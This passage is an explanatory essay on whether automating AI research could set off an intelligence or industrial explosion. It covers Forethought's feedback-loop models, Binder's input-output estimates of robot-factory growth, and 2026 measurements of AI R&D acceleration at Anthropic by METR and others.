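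Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The software loop drives a software intelligence explosion. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them). In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, doing everything from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

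| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it can sustain acceleration by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a new model | 50% | a trillionfold (10¹²) |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and print the chips | 65% | a millionfold (10⁶) |
| Chip production | years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold (10⁵) |

The percentages apply once AI does all the work in the loop, and they don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war. Forethought calls the percentages very rough.

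The production loop has the longest delay, but it is also the most likely to sustain itself. Software and chip design depend on new ideas, which get harder to find, while production can grow by copying. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as materials last, and any improvement in the robots raises the returns further. In chip technology, historical returns of about 5 also favor a self-sustaining loop, but they came from research that used laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, so AI researchers alone would achieve less.

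Forethought expects AI to take over the loops in the order the table lists them. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can collect training data from their own staff. Chip research relies on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass on through apprenticeship. Production needs advanced robots, and robotics has improved relatively slowly.

The estimates of possible gains are even more speculative than the percentages. For software, Forethought assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations, compared with about 10²⁴ for a human's learning. Closing that gap would be a 100,000-fold gain, and Forethought guesses that a further ten-millionfold gain might be possible. Chips could become perhaps a hundred times better with the present type of technology and a million times better near Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary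 computation can use. The figure for production is based on energy captured on Earth, and capturing all of the Sun's energy would increase it another billionfold.

Since the earlier loops keep running when the later ones start, three kinds of explosion are the most plausible:

- A software explosion needs only the software loop.
- An "AI-technology" explosion needs software and chip technology, but no robots. Forethought gives it a 75% chance of accelerating.
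- A "full-stack" explosion needs all three loops, and its chance is 90%.

If the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one could sustain itself would already be about 82%. The lower figure of 75% implies that the loops tend to succeed or fail together. This is reasonable because both depend on how quickly ideas run out.

A weak software loop would therefore delay an explosion without necessarily preventing it. In Forethought's gradual scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as AI takes over the chip industry, until effective compute doubles within months. In its bumpy scenario, software improves a thousandfold very quickly and then slows, and further progress depends on building factories. In its rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in the other loops.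 The first two scenarios reach far superhuman AI only after a long industrial expansion. This expansion would involve mines, power stations and chip suppliers in many countries, which supports Hanson's doubts that there would be a single winner.

### How weak loops add up

Jones's research equation shows why two loops can succeed together when each would fail alone. With a fixed stock of chips, the amount of AI research labour is proportional to software efficiency, A. Now let the number of chips stay fixed while their quality, H, improves, so that

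L = H·A

Suppose AI does all the research on both, with returns of r_A for software and r_H for chip quality. Each doubling of cumulative research effort then doubles research labour r_A + r_H times, and progress accelerates if

r_A + r_H > 1

For example, returns of 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips are both below the threshold, so either loop alone would slow down. Together they give 1.2, which is above it, and progress speeds up. The equation treats better chips as available immediately, so in practice the delay in manufacturing them would slow the acceleration.

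Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* explains the three percentages in words and relies on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. Halperin, Houlden, Davidson and the economist Anton Korinek later published a general model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). It describes an "innovation network", in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive.

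Two kinds of feedback operate in this network. One is technological, as when better software helps chip designers and their chips then help software researchers. The other is economic, because better technology raises output and part of that output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single sector could do so alone.

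In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and add 5% automation in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

A small amount of automation can raise total returns above the threshold if it happens in a field where returns to research are high. Suppose the returns to software research are 0.9, slightly too low, and the returns to chip research are 5, as in the historical record. Suppose also that AI does 5% of the chip research and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. Doubling AI labour then raises the chip research effort by only 0.05 of a doubling, but with returns of 5, this eventually improves chips by 0.25 of a doubling. The total is 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15, which is above the threshold.

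This example would fail with σ below 1, because the 95% of chip research still done by people would soon limit progress. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli's similar condition for software is that the human share of research must keep shrinking fast enough.

Six years is too long for a hard takeoff, but growth would accelerate over that time. On a simple hyperbola, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left, so it would have doubled after three years and reached twelve times its starting value with six months to go. At that pace, progress would depend heavily on how much AI had shortened the time needed to make chips.

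The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a related conclusion in a review of growth theory. Fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate in a wide range of models. Automating research would speed this up, but might not be enough by itself.

### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides the growth of physical production into three stages.

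| Stage | Pace | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | output rises tenfold within a few years | people become more productive with expert instructions |
| Robots build robots | output doubles about once a year | present physical technology, with AI doing all the thinking |
| Nanotechnology | output might double about once a week | falling costs as production grows, and the speed at which living things reproduce |

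The first stage doesn't have to wait for robots, because people can already do the physical work. A tenfold rise over four years would mean doubling about every 14 months, which is almost as fast as the second stage. This growth is harder to justify than the second stage's, because the number of workers hardly changes, so each has to produce about ten times as much.

The annual doubling in the second stage has firmer support. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, used official statistics to calculate it in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). The method is easiest to follow in an economy with only one kind of factory.

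Suppose the factories, machines and robots are worth $100 billion and produce $150 billion of goods a year. The factories use up $75 billion of these goods as materials, parts and energy, and another $10 billion replace worn-out equipment. The remaining $65 billion can become new factories, machines and robots, so the economy can grow by 65% a year. With continuous reinvestment, it doubles in about 13 months.

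If people consume half of the $65 billion, the doubling time rises to about 26 months. If they consume none of it, but new equipment takes six months to start working, the doubling time is about 16 months. The delay matters because the economy could otherwise grow by more than a third in those six months.

A real economy has many industries, and each needs the products of others. Government input-output tables record what every industry buys from every other. Binder's equation is

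x = M·x + D·x + g·B·x

where x lists the output of each industry. M gives the materials used per dollar of output, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B the stock of equipment needed. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest growth rate, g, that satisfies such an equation. In the one-industry example, M is 0.5, D is 0.067 and B is 0.67, which gives g = 0.65.

Binder used American data from 2017 for 398 industries and added two more, one for robots and one for computing. A $30,000 robot that works day and night, doing the work of people paid $30 an hour, pays for itself in about six weeks. The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

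| What the calculation includes | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night, with stops for maintenance | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Robots and computers are a small part of the cost. Even if both were ten times as expensive, the economy in the second row would still double in 25 months or less. But estimates of the computation needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude, so a factor of ten doesn't cover all of the uncertainty. In reply to a reader, Binder accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, though he did not expect this to last long.

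These are the rates for an economy already organised to copy itself. Machinery would make up 17% of its output, up from 1% in the United States today, and construction 20%, up from 5%. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that the shift to such an economy would take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two. This is much slower than Forethought's first stage, mainly because Binder assumes that production methods never improve. They probably would improve if AI could do all human cognitive work, so the estimate is probably cautious.

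### What might stop it

The economy would not run out of most minerals soon. Mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Copper is one of the harder cases. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5% copper, and an economy ten times as large would have to use ore of about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it might take hundreds of times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, since an aluminium cable that carries the same current is thicker but only half as heavy. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised gold and silver as a harder problem, with a quick estimate that getting today's supply from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces.

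Oil is a more immediate constraint. Building the equipment for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, the doubling time in the middle column's second row rises from 11 months to about 18, and with nuclear power it rises to about 17. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. The solar figure is therefore too optimistic unless storage gets cheaper or factories can stop when power is short.

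Other readers thought that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, and that simpler chips would be easier to make in large numbers. He also conceded that one of the broader industries in his data could contain a hidden chip bottleneck. This is a serious gap for forecasting AI progress, because an economy could double its output of steel and robots every year while its output of the most advanced chips, which need some of the most complex machines in the world, grew much more slowly.

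Governments could also forbid the expansion. Binder expects regulation to slow it but not to stop it for good, because any country that allowed robot factories would be vastly richer within a few years, so a ban would have to cover the whole world and last indefinitely. This argument is convincing for ordinary factories, which people can build almost anywhere, but weaker for advanced chips, because their supply chain depends on a few countries that could restrict it together.

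Even without a ban, people might not want so much production. One reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that arms races and leaders who want to remake the world could create demand with no obvious upper limit. The reader answered that these are rather particular scenarios, not the normal result of economic growth. Binder replies that countries that hold back would fall behind their competitors. If two equal countries could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output after two years.

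That gives rival countries a strong motive, but they might not act on it, because countries often pass up faster growth for other reasons. The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave little indication of how likely it was. This is fair, because the input-output tables measure what factories could do once AI and robots can do all the work, while the likelihood depends mostly on whether they ever can and on what people then decide.

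The last objection is that some jobs may resist automation. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. As in the growth models, this assumes that everyone can retrain. Even if they can, production doubling every year would reach that limit in a little over four years.

### Nanotechnology as a late stage, a limit or an omission

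Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario started with molecular machines, but *The Industrial Explosion* puts them last, after years of industrial growth with robots built from ordinary technology. In this account, nanotechnology therefore doesn't speed up the early part of a takeoff, and readers can accept the first two stages without believing in it.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, calls the last stage "atomically precise manufacturing" and discusses the case for doubling times of about a week. Part of that case is the experience curve, the observation that a product usually gets cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each time its total production doubles. If robots also become quicker to make, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the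 last, the doubling time falls to a week after about 18 doublings, or just under five years. By then, a million robots would have become about 260 billion, so the curve would have to hold far beyond anything seen in industry, and materials might run short first.

Living things are also evidence of how fast physical growth could eventually become. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and each new fly has a brain, so biology can already double a stock of computing equipment in that time. Forethought uses this comparison to argue that effective compute might one day double every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as in recent years. Unlike a chip, a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, so useful computers may take longer to copy, but evolution is also unlikely to have found the fastest possible replicator. Binder, in an interview with Forethought, also discusses limits on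 growth from thermodynamics and the organisms that replicate fastest. Used in this way, molecular machinery sets an upper limit on the speed of growth but doesn't indicate when anyone might approach it.

A comment on *The Industrial Explosion* proposes a technology between robots and nanotechnology. AI might grow large amounts of living tissue as quickly as fruit flies multiply, then reshape it into larger animals that could work in factories, much as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. These animals would not need a global supply chain, and the proposal avoids the dispute over diamond machines. But nobody has built such an animal, and growing tissue quickly is much easier than giving it a useful shape.

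Binder's main calculation excludes nanotechnology. It assumes that robots come from factories like those that make cars, so the result would stand even if Smalley was right that molecular assemblers are impossible. But without something much faster than such factories, the physical side of a takeoff would be soft. A thousandfold rise in production takes about ten doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year or ten weeks at one doubling a week.

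## Measurements from AI companies

Most estimates of the returns to software research come from years when people did nearly all of the research. In 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on how much AI contributes. They count the work that AI does, ask staff how much faster it makes them, and measure how quickly new models improve. Only the last of these can show an acceleration directly, and even a real acceleration may depend on growing numbers of staff and chips.

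### How much of the research AI does

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's own statements, that the share had passed 90% by November. This is a large change in how engineers work, but writing code is only part of research, and a share above 90% leaves little room to measure further change.

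Anthropic's newer index grades research work on six levels, from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the pieces. At level 4 AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI system, led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured.

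Anthropic used its own models to assign these levels, so a change in how a model judges the work could look like a change in the work. The index also measures shares of work rather than speed. If AI did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest, or smaller, if AI does extra work that nobody would otherwise have done. An average can also hide differences between projects. Pistillo and colleagues point out that one line of research might already run entirely on AI while people stay involved in most of the others.

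Counts of AI labour are even harder to interpret, because an agent's workday may achieve much more or much less than a person's. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, and by November OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday.

Waiting for people also slows the agents down. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so they could finish up to five times as fast without the wait. This gives companies a strong reason to let the agents make more decisions. So far, people have kept most of the control over research directions and major approvals, such as approval to start an expensive training run.

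In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The system falls well short of AI that can do all of the research. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

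Outside tests are rare and have given mixed results. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude agents research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Chan and colleagues cite more favourable cases, including an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. These three results are too few to establish a success rate, but Kirgis and colleagues' test shows that an agent can complete the engineering without producing research that experts accept.

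### What staff surveys can show

Staff estimates of their own productivity gains are much higher than any measured acceleration. One Anthropic survey suggested that a model called Mythos had made employees four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what question the employees had answered and how long they had spent on it. METR (2026) considered a survey in Anthropic's February risk report weak evidence because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

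By October 2026, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was double their estimate from a few months earlier with the model Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers.

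Even accurate answers would not mean the company was progressing 12 times as fast. Suppose a project takes four weeks of hands-on work and six weeks of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the hands-on work 12 times as fast, the project takes about 6.3 weeks instead of ten, which is only about 1.6 times as fast.

### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the pace of progress. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, to meet it the company must "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress in one year, compared with a baseline without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more if it continues.

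In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that the acceleration was still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report as less definite. METR calculated from the report's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

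METR then published a broader study in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

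The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

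METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If we simply divide the extra speed in that proportion, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old pace instead of 1.9 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also cautions that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months, but it was not confident about this either.

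Earlier estimates were lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, traces them from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in METR's study. These figures came out within about six weeks, but the acceleration itself may not have grown that quickly. METR's figure was higher partly because it included unreleased models.

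On 10 November Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the earlier statement concerns a single model. Zinner points out that there is a good reason to use forecasts, since the research behind an acceleration is already over by the time it shows up in test scores.

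But outsiders can't check those forecasts, and Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also help other developers go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to rely mainly on METR's judgement.

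A twofold acceleration also doesn't show that progress can sustain its own acceleration. METR did not measure progress with the number of researchers and chips held fixed. Ruling out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause doesn't show what would happen if computing power stopped growing.

### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the strength of the loop itself. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI increases research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities of these links and get the condition

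(returns to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

If the three values were 1.2, 0.5 and 1.1, for example, the product would be 0.66, and progress on fixed inputs would slow down. Doubling the middle value would raise the product to 1.32, and progress would accelerate.

The middle link is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration sustains itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Because ideas get harder to find, research effort must rise by about 15% for each point gained to keep progress at the same percentage rate. If each new point raises productivity by that much, the laboratory needs no additional people or chips.

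They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents became available. At that rate, AI provides roughly three fifths of the extra research effort needed, and more staff and computing power must provide the rest. If staff and computing power stopped growing and researchers never duplicated one another's work, the pace of algorithmic progress would fall by about 5% with each point gained, reaching about 59% of its original level after ten points. With a gain of 20% per point, the pace would instead rise by about half over the same ten points.

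The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it has the problems of staff surveys. At 9% per point, 16 points make research about four times as productive. If the true gain over those 16 points were only twofold, the figure would be 4.4% per point. The October polls would imply a higher figure, and a doubling of productivity over fewer than about five points would put it above the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill describe the calibration in their METR note as "very loose" and a first draft. They and their co-authors also think the gain per point has been rising recently, so a value below 15% today doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

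A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. With a strength of 9/15, or 0.6, an initial gain leads to a second gain 0.6 times as large, then a third 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the initial gain. The table assumes that staff and chips grow steadily and that the strength of the loop stays constant.

| Rise in research productivity per point | Strength of the loop | Eventual pace of algorithmic progress, relative to no feedback |
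|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 3% | 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 9% | 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 12% | 0.8 | 5 times |
| 15% | 1 | keeps rising |

METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that progress doesn't yet sustain its own acceleration. If AI caused most of the doubling, the feedback loop's strength would be roughly 0.4 to 0.5. This comparison is rough because METR measured overall progress, which also comes from training compute, and because later rounds of feedback may not have taken effect yet.

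The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to become five to ten times stronger to produce an explosion, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a factor of about 1.7. On their scale, Naam's estimate would mean that each point now raises research productivity by 1.5% to 3%, not 9%. Much of the difference probably arises because Cunningham and colleagues start from engineers' reports about their own work, while Naam gives weight to results and read OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat.

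A loop as weak as Naam's would eventually make algorithmic progress only 11% to 25% faster, which is hard to reconcile with METR's later estimate if AI caused most of the acceleration. But METR measured well-specified tasks, and Naam could still be right about research that is harder to define.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for this possibility by separating narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities, perhaps along with mathematics and programming, might accelerate without the broad ones if the broad ones depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, a model has to speed up code that trains a small language model. The test is scored automatically and is close to real AI research, but a model that excels at it may still be poor at choosing what to investigate.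 Tadepalli's separate conditions for efficiency and capability raise a similar problem within research itself.

The calculation also leaves out the feedback from revenue to chips and data, which Cunningham and colleagues think is clearly already happening at individual companies. That feedback could push the combined loop past the threshold, but only as fast as new chips arrive.

Companies could reduce much of this uncertainty by publishing a few more figures. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how quickly algorithms are improving inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for research.

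### The case for preparing

Several people with access to such data think an explosion is possible. Chan and colleagues include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They argue that software alone could compress years of AI progress into months or less. They think the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold needed for this but are probably approaching it.

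They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. If the returns to software research, r, were between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held progress back, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

The assumption that nothing else holds progress back is strong. The estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill, and their simple correction for a fixed supply of chips puts all of them below 1. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on computing power is mixed and they lack direct evidence on delays such as long training runs.

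They also discuss data, which most of the quantitative models leave out. The supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for AI systems that outperform them. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can instead generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Much of AI research also allows quick tests, whereas biology often depends on slow and expensive experiments. This makes a narrow acceleration in AI research more plausible than an equally fast one across all of science.

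Chan and colleagues also argue that adding researchers could matter a great deal because progress would slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many. This is weak evidence, since losing an essential input usually hurts more than adding more of it helps. With equal weights on labour and computing power and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research effort to 18% of its original level, while a tenfold increase in labour raises it by only 82%.

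Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare even if an explosion isn't likely, because the possible harm is very large and progress would be too fast for normal policymaking. AI could also speed up threats more than defences. For example, a virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. They want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer or limit an explosion, and prepare society for its effects. They mention "atom-by-atom" manufacturing as a technology that an explosion might bring sooner, but their mechanism for the explosion doesn't involve it.

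These recommendations are easier to defend than a forecast of a hard takeoff. Better reporting would be useful even if the loop were weak, because it would show how close the threshold was. Limiting research would do more harm than better reporting if the danger were small, so it needs stronger evidence.

Researchers who agree that the process is possible still disagree about how far it would go. Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Interviewees at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. The company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, but their employers' value depends on rapid progress.
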